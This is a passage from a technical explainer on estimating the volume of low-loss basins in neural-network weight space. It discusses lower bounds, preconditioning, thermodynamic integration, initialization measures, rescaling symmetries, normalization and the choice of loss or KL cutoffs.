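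For larger networks, they used Adam's second moments. On both Pythia 31M and the classifier with 3.4 million weights, the estimates rose and the samples spread less widely. The new estimates were several standard deviations above most of the simple ones, so sampling more directions would probably not have raised them as much. On Pythia, however, the increase was modest throughout training. This could mean that the simple estimate was already fairly good or that Adam's second moments describe Pythia's basin poorly, and the estimates alone can't show which.

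### A confident lower bound

Although the estimate is usually far too low, it is very unlikely to be much too high. This follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative can exceed m times its average with a probability of at most 1/m. If the estimate were more than 100 times the true volume in over 1% of runs, those runs alone would push its average above the true volume, but the average is correct. More generally,

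probability(estimate ≥ 10ᵈ × true volume) ≤ 10⁻ᵈ.

The chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is therefore at most one in 10¹⁰⁰, and an error of that size hardly matters for a network whose samples differ by thousands of orders of magnitude. For practical purposes, the estimate is a lower bound on the volume of the star domain. The bound holds for any number of directions and any shape, quadratic or not.

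It also gives researchers a simple way to choose between preconditioners. If P has determinant 1 and is chosen independently of the directions used for the final estimate, the larger of two estimates for the same anchor is almost certainly closer to the truth. Trying several settings and keeping the largest result weakens the guarantee only slightly. With ten settings, the chance that any of them overestimates by d orders of magnitude is at most ten times as high as with one.

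The guarantee covers only errors from random sampling. It does not cover errors that arise when the binary search misses the first crossing and returns a radius that is too long.

### Comparing two lower bounds

The volume hypothesis requires comparing different networks, and two lower bounds don't settle which of two volumes is larger. The ellipsoid shows how badly a comparison can go wrong. Compare it with a ball of radius 2 in the same 1,000 dimensions:

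| Region | True volume, in unit balls | Simple estimate from 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid with half-axes of 1 and 10 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁷² |
| Ball of radius 2 | 10³⁰¹ | 10³⁰¹ |

The ball's estimated volume is 129 orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoid's, but the ellipsoid's true volume is 199 orders of magnitude larger than the ball's. Neither estimate is too high, so both are consistent with Markov's inequality. Repeating the measurement would give the same wrong ranking every time, because the radius in almost every direction is around 1.4 in the ellipsoid and exactly 2 in the ball.

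Fan and colleagues, who use the simple estimate without a preconditioner, acknowledge that a small basin can look large if a random direction aligns with one of its flat axes. They argue that such errors don't matter if the differences between basins are larger than the errors, as they appear to be in their experiments. In support, they report that the networks rank in much the same order with 50 directions as with 500, although all the volumes are smaller with 50. For some datasets, the sampled radii of the networks they compare don't overlap.

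These checks make it unlikely that a few lucky directions produced the rankings. But they can't rule out a difference in shape, because that difference depends on directions that neither 50 nor 500 samples would contain. The ellipsoid and the ball, for example, would pass both checks.

The simple estimate can also depend on which directions happen to be sampled. For the normally trained version of the classifier with 3.4 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose report that a single outlier direction completely dominates the estimate. That direction almost reached the range of the preconditioned samples, and without it the estimate would have been much lower.

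Comparisons are more trustworthy if the two basins have similar shapes. If one is a scaled-up copy of the other, both estimates fall short by about the same factor, so the estimated ratio of their volumes is roughly correct. Networks with the same architecture may well have similarly shaped basins, but the shapes could also differ between networks that generalize and networks that memorize. A ranking that survives a good preconditioner is better evidence than one from the simple estimate alone, because the preconditioner removes part of the shortfall that could have caused the ranking. Settling which basin is larger would require an upper bound on the smaller volume that lies below the lower bound on the larger one. Random directions can't provide an upper bound, because the basin might always extend further in a direction that nobody sampled.

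### Finding the true volume

Scherlis and Belrose changed the emphasis of their paper between its two versions. In the January 2025 version, they conclude that their method is "demonstrably more accurate than prior state of the art" and take the results on trained networks as a sign that the estimates at least correlate with the true values. In the April version, they describe the existing estimator as one that often provides only a lower bound, and present importance sampling as a way to improve that bound. They also propose thermodynamic integration as a way to find the true volume.

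This technique, which physicists developed to calculate free energies, replaces random directions with a random walk inside the region. A walk can find long axes because it moves along them one small step at a time. In the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid, random directions reach the edge at a distance of 1.41 from the centre, while a walk that has run long enough is typically about 7.1 from the centre, where the volume lies.

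A walk alone doesn't give a volume, so the method ties it to the anchor with an imaginary spring of adjustable strength κ. A very strong spring holds the walk in a small Gaussian cloud whose size is known exactly. Weakening the spring in stages lets the walk spread out until it covers the whole region, and the average squared distance from the anchor at each stage determines how much the accessible volume has grown. The result is

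ln V = (n/2) ln(2π/κ_max) + ln f + ½ ∫ ⟨d²⟩ dκ,

where κ_max is the strongest spring, f is the fraction of its Gaussian cloud that lies inside the region, and ⟨d²⟩ is the average squared distance at strength κ. The integral runs from 0 to κ_max.

Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, tested this method against direct counting. They studied disks packed tightly in a box, where each stable packing has its own basin of attraction. For 8 to 16 disks, they could start from up to 100 million random arrangements and count how often each packing resulted. These frequencies agreed very well with the volumes from thermodynamic integration, even though the basins had complicated shapes.

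Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, show why sampling random points fails. They measured basins for packings of 32 spheres, which have 93 dimensions. In a disordered packing, only about one in 10³⁰ points at the distances where most of the volume lies belonged to the basin. For a star domain, this is also the fraction of random directions that reach that far. Their walks used both springs that pull inward and springs that push outward, and they combined the samples from all the walks with a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty. The resulting volumes were in excellent agreement with those from thermodynamic integration.

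The main drawback is the computing time. *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2015) reports between 10 and 10,000 processor hours per packing, for packings of up to 128 spheres. The largest of these problems has 381 dimensions, less than a tenth of the number of weights in the digits network. Much of the time went to letting the spheres settle after every step to check whether the walk was still in the same basin of attraction. For a low-loss region, checking a step takes only one forward pass over the data, so the method might be practical for a small network.

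However, a walk through a network's weight space can follow curved valleys, so it would measure the whole connected region and not just the star domain. For a fair comparison, the walk would also have to reject any point whose straight line back to the anchor crosses the cutoff, and checking this takes several more forward passes per step. If the connected region has infinite ordinary volume, the integral has no finite value, but weighting the region by the initialization measure would fix this.

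For larger networks, researchers could use Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of the loss downhill but adds random noise at every step to keep exploring. Scherlis and Belrose warn that such samplers can need unrealistically long runs to explore a deep network properly. A walk that stops too early will usually miss the more distant parts of the region, so the average squared distance and the volume both come out too small. Thermodynamic integration can therefore fail in the same direction as the method it is supposed to check, unless independent walks from different starting points agree.

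*From Global to Local* (2025) presents a benchmark for samplers of this kind, which also use a spring-like term to stay near the anchor. The benchmark tests whether they correctly estimate the local learning coefficient, the exponent λ in the approximation V ≈ cε^λ for small cutoffs ε. This exponent describes how fast the volume shrinks as the cutoff tightens. Accurate estimates would show that a sampler explores the neighbourhood well, but they wouldn't give the volume, which also depends on the constant c. For example, if the ellipsoid and the ball of radius 2 both come from quadratic losses, they have the same exponent of 500, even though their volumes differ by 199 orders of magnitude.

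## How does the answer depend on the distribution the weights are drawn from?

The choice of distribution can change the answer by hundreds of orders of magnitude, even for a small network, and can reverse which of two basins counts as larger. A basin's probability depends on both its width and its distance from the origin, where all weights are zero. Ordinary volume depends only on the width, but it is often infinite.

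### Weights that do nothing

Scherlis and Belrose found infinite basin volumes in their small digits network. Several pixels are blank in every image they used to measure KL divergence, so the network always multiplies the weights attached to those pixels by zero. The network's 4,810 weights match a design with 64 input pixels, one hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. In that design, a single blank pixel lets 64 weights take any value without changing the KL divergence, so the basin extends infinitely in 64 directions.

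The simple estimate would still be finite, because a random direction almost never runs exactly along the free weights. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ must stay between −1 and 1, and w₂ has no effect. The basin is an endless strip with an infinite area. At an angle θ from the w₁ axis, the squared radius is 1/cos²θ:

| Angle from the w₁ axis | r² | Chance of landing within r of the origin |
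|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.03 | 40% |
| 30° | 1.33 | 49% |
| 50° | 2.42 | 70% |
| 70° | 8.55 | 99% |

The r² values average 3.33, which gives an area of 10.5. If the last direction were at 85° instead of 70°, the estimated area would be 107. *Hessian and Basin volume*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, objects that random sampling estimates an infinite quantity, so the typical estimate keeps growing as the number of samples increases.

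The last column of the table assumes that both weights come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of landing within a distance r of the origin is then 1 − e^(−r²/2), and averaging this over all directions gives the probability of landing in the strip. Averaging over the four directions gives 64%, and replacing 70° with 85° raises this only to 65%. The true value is 68%.

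Another way to get a finite volume is to count weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in many training runs, as part of the loss. This usually keeps the basin from extending forever in any direction. For a quadratic approximation, *Hessian and Basin volume* recommends adding a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. The constant is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, so a completely flat direction gets a length proportional to σ. Dropping the flat directions would be worse, because two networks with different numbers of them would then have volumes in different units.

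### Integrating along each direction

The initialization measure requires a small change to the radial formula. A narrow cone that starts at the anchor consists of thin slices, and the size of the slice at distance t is proportional to tⁿ⁻¹. Adding up the slices out to the edge gives rⁿ/n, which leads to the ordinary volume. For the probability, each slice also needs a weight equal to the density ρ of the initialization distribution at that point:

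P = S × the average over u of ∫ ρ(θ + tu) tⁿ⁻¹ dt, with t running from 0 to r(u).

Here θ is the anchor and S is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If the basin were the whole of weight space, the formula would give exactly 1. A preconditioner works as before, with each sample divided by |v|ⁿ.

The integral needs some care because the integrand changes extremely fast. For a Gaussian, its logarithm is

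−|θ + tu|²/(2σ²) + (n − 1) ln t + a constant.

As t increases, the density falls and the slices grow. In a typical direction, the two effects balance at a distance of about σ√n, where the integrand has a narrow peak. With a million weights, the peak is 1,000σ from the anchor and only about 0.7σ wide. Scherlis and Belrose use Laplace's method, which replaces the logarithm of the integrand with a parabola. The problem then becomes finding the area under part of a bell curve, which the standard error function gives. They report that the approximation error is smaller than the computer's rounding error.

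If the basin ends well before σ√n in a given direction, nearly all of the integral along that direction comes from just inside the edge, and the integral grows roughly like rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge. Once the edge is beyond the peak near σ√n, moving it farther out adds almost nothing. A direction in which the basin never ends therefore counts about as much as one in which it ends slightly beyond σ√n.

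### Width and distance

If a basin is small enough that the density hardly varies inside it, its probability is roughly its volume times the density at the anchor. Taking logarithms gives

−ln P ≈ −ln V + d²/(2σ²) + (n/2) ln(2πσ²),

where V is the ordinary volume and d is the anchor's distance from the origin. The first term depends on the basin's width and the second on its location. The third is the same for all networks with the same architecture and initialization. In the earlier one-weight example, moving the basin from 0 to 3 adds 9/2 = 4.5 to −ln P, and e^4.5 is about 90, which is why the probability fell almost ninetyfold.

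Real networks often use a different σ for each layer. In that case, d²/σ² becomes the sum, over all weights, of the squared weight divided by its layer's σ².

Growing weights can make a network look much less probable without making its basin any narrower. Consider two networks with 1,000 weights each, one with a typical (root mean square) weight of 0.1 and the other with a typical weight of 0.2. The table shows how many orders of magnitude the second and third terms take off the probability, with the third term set to zero at σ = 0.1:

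| Typical weight | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 217 | 355 |
| 0.2 | 869 | 518 |

If training doubles the weights of a network with σ = 0.1, its probability falls by about 650 orders of magnitude, even if the basin's width stays the same. Doubling σ makes the network with small weights less probable, because it spreads the distribution more thinly near the origin, but makes the network with large weights more probable.

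The ranking of the two networks can also change. Suppose the basin of the network with large weights has 10⁴⁰⁰ times the volume of the other, making it about 2.5 times as wide in every direction. It is about 250 orders of magnitude less probable than the other basin with σ = 0.1, but about 237 orders of magnitude more probable with σ = 0.2. Anyone who claims that one network is more probable than another therefore needs to state the initialization.

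The approximation gets worse if the basin extends towards the origin. For the network with a typical weight of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, shrinking every weight by 5% raises the density by 85 orders of magnitude. If the network still works there, that part of the basin may contribute far more probability than the region around the anchor. Random directions seldom point towards the origin, so the radial estimate can miss this contribution, and a preconditioner based only on the loss isn't designed to find it.

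### Which distribution is the right one?

The initialization distribution is the natural choice for estimating how likely a random starting point is to be a working network. It is less clearly suited to comparing trained networks, whose weights may have grown a lot. *Hessian and Basin volume* asks whether to use a Gaussian based on the expected size of the final weights instead, and what to do if the weights are largest in the middle of training.

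For a fixed volume, the approximate formula gives the highest probability when σ equals the network's typical weight. But if we chose σ separately for each network, we would be comparing probabilities under different distributions. Using one wider Gaussian for all the networks would avoid this, although the result would no longer be the probability of drawing them at initialization.

Another option is to centre the Gaussian on the anchor. EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed their method, mentions this in a follow-up post as the usual choice for learning coefficients. This choice removes the distance term and leaves a measure of width in which directions where the basin never ends have a limited effect. EleutherAI uses a Gaussian centred on zero in the post, because the weights are initialised around zero.

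The same post describes an experiment with random networks whose weight scale varied from about 0.3 to 3.2 times the standard value. EleutherAI expected networks with larger weights to have smaller local volumes, but did not find this. If the Gaussian was fixed, multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply the distance term by a hundred, so the basins must have become much wider to compensate. The Gaussian may instead have grown along with the weights. The result is hard to interpret because the post doesn't report width and distance separately.

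The initialization also affects how well the probability predicts the result of training. Joar Skalse was one of the researchers who compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, which here means drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. He points out that the two match only for some initialization distributions. If every weight starts at exactly zero, for example, the initialization measure puts all its probability on the origin. Every basin that doesn't contain the origin then has a probability of zero, so the measure can't predict which of them training will reach. A Gaussian with a very small σ comes close to this case, since dividing σ by ten multiplies the distance term by a hundred.

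### Probability as description length

The negative logarithm of the probability P is also the amount of information needed to specify the network. Suppose two people have identical random number generators that draw networks from the initialization distribution. One can describe a basin to the other by giving the number of the first draw that lands in it. That number is about 1/P on average, so writing it in binary takes about log₂(1/P) bits.

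Scherlis and Belrose reach this interpretation through the bits-back argument, which Hinton and Van Camp introduced in 1993. Take the earlier example of a weight for which any value in an eighth of its range is good enough. A sender who writes the weight with ten binary digits has 1,024 possible values, of which 128 are good enough. Sending one of them takes ten bits, but the sender's choice among the 128 can carry seven bits of another message. The receiver gets those seven bits back after working out which values were good enough, so the weight itself uses only three bits. With twenty digits, the choice would carry seventeen bits, and the weight would still use three.

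For a whole network, the net message length is exactly −log₂ P bits if the sender picks a point in the basin according to the initialization distribution. Scherlis and Belrose's formula assumes that all points in the basin are equally likely. This gives a message at least as long, and the two lengths are equal only if the initialization density is constant across the basin. A weight that has no effect adds nothing to the exact length, because any value works.

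The full description also includes the training data, which take fewer bits to encode if the network predicts them well. If two networks fit the data equally well, the one with the more probable basin gives the shorter total description. According to the minimum description length principle, that network should generalize better.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a similar code using ordinary volume. It restricts the weights to a bounded region and divides the region's volume by the volume of all settings that behave almost identically to the network. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits needed to specify the network. The bound keeps the volumes finite, but the region's size is another choice that affects the answer. If the allowed range of every weight doubles and the set of near-identical settings stays the same, the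 description gets one bit longer per weight.

In their code, a looser cutoff means the network takes fewer bits to specify but the data takes more bits to encode, and the best cutoff is inversely proportional to the number of examples. The volume in their code includes every weight setting that gives nearly the same outputs, anywhere in weight space. A local volume covers only one star domain, so the description length calculated from it is generally longer than necessary.

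In experiments on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, Urdshals and colleagues found that models with larger learning coefficients tended to be harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing the weights with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is only indirect evidence for the link between volume and description length, because a learning coefficient isn't a volume.

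### Why does Pythia 31M seem to need 39 bits per weight?

The estimate for Pythia 31M implies a description that seems too long. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of one in 10 to the power 360 million, using 20 passages with a total of 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words). That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-31M* lists 30,494,720 weights, so this is about 39 bits per weight.

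A computer usually stores a weight in 16 or 32 bits. The download page for EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* indicates a 16-bit file, so the entire network takes about 490 million bits to specify. It seems odd that specifying a network that merely behaves similarly should take more than twice as many bits.

The distance term is one explanation, because the Gaussian code, unlike the file, is very inefficient for large weights. A weight ten standard deviations from zero takes 72 bits for its distance alone, while the file still stores it in 16. The distance term would account for the seven bits above 32 if Pythia's typical weight were 3.2 times its initial standard deviation, and for all 23 bits above 16 if it were 5.7 times.

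The other explanation is that the estimate is a lower bound on the probability, and therefore an upper bound on the number of bits. Removing seven bits per weight would require a basin about 150 times as wide, on average, as the estimate implies, and removing 23 would require one about ten million times as wide.

The distance term probably matters a lot. Without it, 39 bits would mean that each weight could vary only within about four trillionths of its initial standard deviation. But EleutherAI distributes the model in a 16-bit format with only about three significant digits, so the model's behaviour probably doesn't depend on such tiny changes.

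The lower bound probably matters too, because some of Pythia's weights go unused, like those attached to the blank pixels. The weight counts on the model card imply a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, each with 256 input weights that the network uses only when the token appears in the text. The 20 passages contain at most 10,926 different tokens, so at least 39,378 never appear. Their ten million input weights, a third of the total, have no effect on the measured KL divergence.

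These unused weights should add no bits, but random directions mix them with weights that matter, so the simple estimate includes bits for them too. If they account for an average share of the total, leaving them out would reduce the estimate from 39 bits per weight to about 26. A researcher could exclude them exactly by keeping them fixed and measuring the basin only in the remaining directions, since they multiply the true probability by 1.

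## How do the scaling of the weights and the choice of cutoff change the result?

Rescaling a network's layers can change its measured volume by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude without changing what the network computes. A different cutoff can change the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, but it tends to change every basin by a similar amount, so their ranking usually stays the same. Rescaling can affect one network in a comparison but not the other.

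### Rescaling a network without changing its function

Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each hidden unit. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so multiplying its input by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. If we multiply every weight in one layer by a and divide every weight in the next layer by a, the two changes cancel, and the network gives the same output for every input.

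In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact to object to flatness as an explanation of generalization. The rescaled network generalizes exactly as well as the original, but it can look much sharper. In the two-weight network from earlier, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at the point (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points.

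The effect on ordinary volume follows from counting weights. Suppose the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂. Rescaling stretches weight space by a factor of a along n₁ axes and shrinks it by the same factor along n₂ axes, so every region's volume changes by a factor of

a^(n₁ − n₂).

This factor is the determinant of the rescaling. Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines and doesn't change any network's loss, so it maps the star domain around the original anchor onto the star domain around the rescaled one. The local volume therefore changes by exactly this factor.

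A network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs has 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights in its first layer and 256 × 10 = 2,560 in its second, if we ignore the biases (constants added to each unit's input). With a = 2, the volume grows by a factor of 2¹⁹⁸¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁵⁹⁶⁰⁰. Making the first layer's weights 12.3% larger increases the volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude, the size of the gap Huang and colleagues reported between good and bad basins in another network.

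Measuring the whole low-loss region instead of a star domain doesn't help. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected region around any minimum has infinite volume unless one of the layers is entirely zero. When the layers have equal numbers of weights, the proof takes a small box around the minimum and rescales it repeatedly, by enough that the copies never overlap. Every copy has the same volume and lies in the region, so the region's volume is infinite. By this measure, all minima are equally flat. A star domain usually gives a finite estimate, but it depends on the value of a.

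### Why the two-weight example is an exception

Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the weights of the two-weight network doesn't change the area of its star domain. They calculated the area around the point (b, 1/b) and found that it doesn't depend on b. The area is about 0.68 at both (1, 1) and (3, 1/3). They suggest that basin volume may be more robust to rescaling than other measures of flatness, but say it is unclear whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

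Rescaling multiplies the volume by the determinant, which is a^(1 − 1) = 1 in the example because each layer has one weight. With a second input, the first layer would have two weights and the second layer one, so a = 2 would double the volume. The invariance therefore holds only when the layers have equal numbers of weights. The layers of Fan and colleagues' own digits network have unequal numbers of weights (200,704, 32,768 and 1,280).

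### Does this happen in ordinary training?

Nobody normally rescales a network by hand before measuring it, but the objection still matters because trained networks don't always have weights of similar size. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained an image classifier with batches of 128 examples and again with batches of 8,192. Without weight decay, the small-batch network appeared to lie in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a narrow one, but with weight decay the large-batch network looked flatter. The small-batch network generalized better in both cases.

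The apparent width of a valley depended on the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates per pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more. A step of fixed length is then larger relative to the weights, and the valley looks narrower. The size of the weights did not affect what the network computed, because batch normalization rescaled each unit's outputs to a standard spread.

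Batch normalization makes the volume problem worse because one layer can be rescaled without adjusting another. Multiplying the n weights of a normalized layer by a factor a leaves the function unchanged and multiplies the volume by aⁿ. Even the star domain then has infinite volume. If a small change to the layer's weights is harmless, scaling up the changed weights is harmless too, so the region contains a cone that widens without limit.

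### Filter normalization

Li and colleagues' solution is to measure each step relative to the weights it changes. A filter is the group of weights that produces one unit's output. In filter normalization, a researcher draws a random direction and then gives the part belonging to each filter the same length as the filter itself:

d_f ← |θ_f| × d_f/|d_f|,

where θ_f is the filter and d_f is the corresponding part of the direction. Moving a tenth of the way along such a direction changes every filter by 10% of its length. With this method, Li and colleagues found that networks that looked flatter also had lower test error.

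This formula is suitable for plots but not for volumes, because it leaves out directions that change some filters proportionally more than others. Fan and colleagues instead multiply each random number by the length of the filter it belongs to. That is a change of coordinates, so the radial formula still works, but the result is in different units. If the radius is measured in the new coordinates,

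normalized volume = V / (the product of |θ_f|^(n_f) over all filters),

where V is the ordinary volume and n_f is the number of weights in filter f. The unit of length for each weight is the length of its own filter. Rescaling whole layers changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the normalized volume stays the same.

The invariance doesn't extend to every kind of rescaling. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing weights of only some hidden units also leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual units still changes several measures proposed as scale invariant. The table shows the effect of applying this rescaling to half the hidden units of the 784-256-10 network, assuming all units start with weights of equal size. Layer normalization is a variant that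 uses the length of a whole layer's weights instead of each filter's.

| Measure | Change, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volume | +29,824 |
| Volume with layer normalization | −9,849 |
| Volume with filter normalization | −124 |

Filter normalization removes nearly all of the change. The rest comes from the output layer, where each filter contains outgoing weights from both kinds of hidden unit, so its length doesn't scale in exact proportion to the weights from either kind.

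### Do Fan and colleagues correct for the units?

Fan and colleagues describe the scaled directions but no correction for the product of the filter lengths. They could recover the ordinary volume by adding n_f × ln|θ_f| to the logarithm of their estimate for every filter f, where n_f is the number of weights in the filter and |θ_f| is its length. Scherlis and Belrose avoid a change of units by requiring their preconditioner to have a determinant of 1.

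That correction would also bring back the dependence on a, so leaving it out isn't necessarily a mistake. The normalized volume measures how large a relative change the network tolerates, while the ordinary volume measures how large an absolute change. If two networks' basins have the same ordinary volume but one network's weights are all twice as large as the other's, the normalized volume for the network with larger weights is smaller by a factor of 2ⁿ. For Fan and colleagues' digits network, which has about 235,000 weights and biases, that is about 70,800 orders of magnitude.

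The volume hypothesis needs the absolute volume. A random search uses the same units everywhere in weight space, so its chance of hitting a basin doesn't depend on the length of the filters at the basin's centre. A ranking based on normalized volumes therefore supports the hypothesis only if it also holds without the normalization. Huang and colleagues, who use filter normalization for their sharpness plots, end by asking how to define volume correctly in a space where rescaling makes no difference.

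Normalized volumes also depend on the details of the normalization, so volumes from different papers are not comparable. By definition, directions with layer normalization and filter normalization should have the same total length. But *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports average lengths of 33.1 and 21.5 for the same network, perhaps because the two procedures treated some parameters differently. In a network with a million weights, changing the unit of length by that ratio in every direction would change the measured volume by about 190,000 orders of magnitude.

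### What the initialization measure solves

The initialization measure has a fixed unit of length, the standard deviation σ of the initial weights, and keeps every volume finite. But it gives different basin volumes for rescaled copies of the same network.

Suppose that the typical weight in each layer of the 784-256-10 network equals that layer's σ, and that the basin is small enough for the earlier approximation to hold. Doubling the first layer and halving the second makes the ordinary volume 59,600 orders of magnitude larger. It also moves the first layer away from the origin, which lowers the probability density by 130,300 orders of magnitude. The rescaled basin is therefore about 70,700 orders of magnitude less probable. In this example, the probability is highest at a = 1, where the scale of the weights matches the initialization.

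The result should differ between copies if it measures how likely a random draw is to land near a particular anchor, because the copies differ in probability. This is a drawback if the volume is supposed to describe the function, since the result then depends on which copy training happened to reach. The total probability of drawing the function anywhere in weight space would avoid this problem because it includes every copy.

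### How volume grows with the cutoff

If the loss or KL divergence is quadratic and zero at the anchor, the distance to the edge grows with the square root of the cutoff in every direction. With n weights, the ordinary volume is therefore proportional to the cutoff to the power n/2. For Pythia 31M, which has 30.5 million weights, raising the cutoff tenfold should increase the volume by about 15.2 million orders of magnitude, or about 4% of the 360 million orders in Scherlis and Belrose's estimate. If all basins follow this rule, changing the cutoff does not change their ranking.

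Scherlis and Belrose tested the rule by varying the KL cutoff. On Pythia, the estimated volume followed a rough power law in the cutoff, with an exponent consistent with n/2. The result was similar on the ConvNeXt classifier, which has 3.4 million weights, for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats.

The method failed at both ends of the range of cutoffs. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ nats, the estimated volume dropped sharply for a poisoned ConvNeXt, one trained to fit its training data but answer wrongly on other data from the same distribution. Scherlis and Belrose traced the drop to rounding error, which kept the binary search from converging. A researcher who used only this cutoff could have mistaken the drop for a real difference between poisoned and normal networks.

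The preconditioner failed at high cutoffs. On Pythia, preconditioning with Adam's second moments gave smaller estimates than using no preconditioner at 10 nats and above. On the ConvNeXt, the failure began at a lower cutoff. The second moments describe the cost function near the anchor, and at high cutoffs the edge of the region is too far away for them to be a good guide. Raising ε, which makes the preconditioner milder, counteracted the problem on Pythia.

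A cutoff of 10 nats is too loose to be useful, because the basin would include a network that has learned nothing and gives each of Pythia's 50,304 tokens the same probability. That network's KL divergence from Pythia is ln 50,304, or 10.8 nats, minus the average entropy (uncertainty) of Pythia's predictions. The result is less than 10 nats unless Pythia predicts every next token with near certainty.

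### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the full formula that defines the local learning coefficient λ:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(m − 1),

where ε is measured upward from the loss at the minimum and m is a whole number that is often 1. If m is 1, this is the earlier approximation cε^λ, and λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated error halves.

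For the loss w₁² + w₂², the area where the loss is below the cutoff ε is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues give λ = 1/4. Reducing the cutoff by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first area by the same factor but the second only tenfold. An ordinary quadratic minimum in n parameters has λ = n/2, and directions flatter than quadratic lower it.

To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues use a Langevin walk with a pull back to the anchor. The estimate is

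λ ≈ (D/ln D) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the anchor),

where D is the number of training examples. Leaving aside the pull, each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the result, a direction in which the loss grows with the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a direction with no effect contributes nothing.

Rescaling does not change this coefficient, λ, because the factor a^(n₁ − n₂) is the same at every cutoff and so affects only c. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that estimates of λ also stayed the same, up to statistical error, when the rescaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, as long as the walk used suitable preconditioning.

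But the constant c can decide which of two basins is larger. Suppose one basin's volume is 10¹⁰⁰ × ε⁴⁰⁰ and another's is 10²⁵⁰ × ε⁵⁰⁰. The second is 50 orders of magnitude larger at a cutoff of 0.1, but 50 orders smaller at 0.01. The basin with the smaller λ is always larger once the cutoff is low enough, but that cutoff may be too low to reach. If the constants differed by 10,000 orders of magnitude and the coefficients by 100, the order of the basins would reverse at a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

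Scherlis and Belrose chose to measure the volume itself because they want to compare different networks at cutoffs that aren't close to zero. Their exponent of n/2 is surprising because in learning-coefficient research n/2 is an upper limit that real networks stay below. They suggest that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of loss, or from the Gaussian measure, which limits the contribution of flat directions.

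The method itself could also be responsible. Consider a network with 1,000 weights whose cost is the sum of the squares of 500 weights and the fourth powers of the other 500. The true volume grows as the cutoff to the power 500/2 + 500/4 = 375. But at a low cutoff, the squares determine the radius in almost every random direction, so the simple estimate grows as the cutoff to the power 500, which is n/2, even though half the directions aren't quadratic.

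Restricting the region to a star domain raises the exponent too. In the two-weight valley, lowering the cutoff from 0.04 to 0.0004 shrinks the star domain's area by a factor of 31, from 0.68 to 0.022, while the part of the valley within a fixed small distance of the anchor would shrink only about tenfold. The star domain shrinks faster because straight lines from the anchor leave the valley sooner as the cutoff falls and the valley narrows. A slope of n/2 is therefore weak evidence that real basins are quadratic.

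### Loss cutoffs and KL cutoffs

With a fixed loss cutoff, the loss can rise further around anchors that fit the data better. If the cutoff is 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.099 around an anchor with a loss of 0.001, but by only 0.02 around an anchor with a loss of 0.08. If the two basins are quadratic with the same curvature, the first is more than twice as wide in every direction. An anchor with a loss above 0.1 has no basin. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle networks that generalize well despite a high loss.

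A KL cutoff avoids this because every anchor's KL divergence from itself is zero. It also works for networks that haven't reached a minimum, such as a language model partway through training. In such a network, the loss falls in some directions, so a region defined by loss would include networks with lower loss than the anchor.

On training data that the anchor fits almost perfectly, a cutoff on KL divergence and a cutoff on loss are nearly the same. Suppose the anchor gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, a changed network gives it 90%, and both put the remaining probability on a single wrong label. The KL divergence is then about 0.100, and the changed network's loss is 0.105. The choice of cutoff therefore matters most for data that the anchor doesn't predict with confidence, which usually means data outside the training set.

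Scherlis and Belrose mostly measure KL divergence on held-out data, so their regions contain networks that behave like the anchor on new examples, including its mistakes. The volume hypothesis is about the region defined by a loss cutoff on the training data, which also includes networks that behave quite differently on new examples. They expect KL regions to be a good proxy for this region because the Hessian of the loss is closely related to the Hessian of the KL divergence. This is reasonable near a well-fitted anchor, but the relationship between the Hessians gives little information about how far the two regions extend.

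Another approach avoids a sharp cutoff. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) measures local entropy, the logarithm of the amount of low-loss weight space at a fixed distance from a trained network. Every direction counts, but those with lower loss count more, so a tiny difference in loss can't move a network from inside the region to outside it. The researcher still has to choose the distance and how steeply the weighting falls as loss rises.

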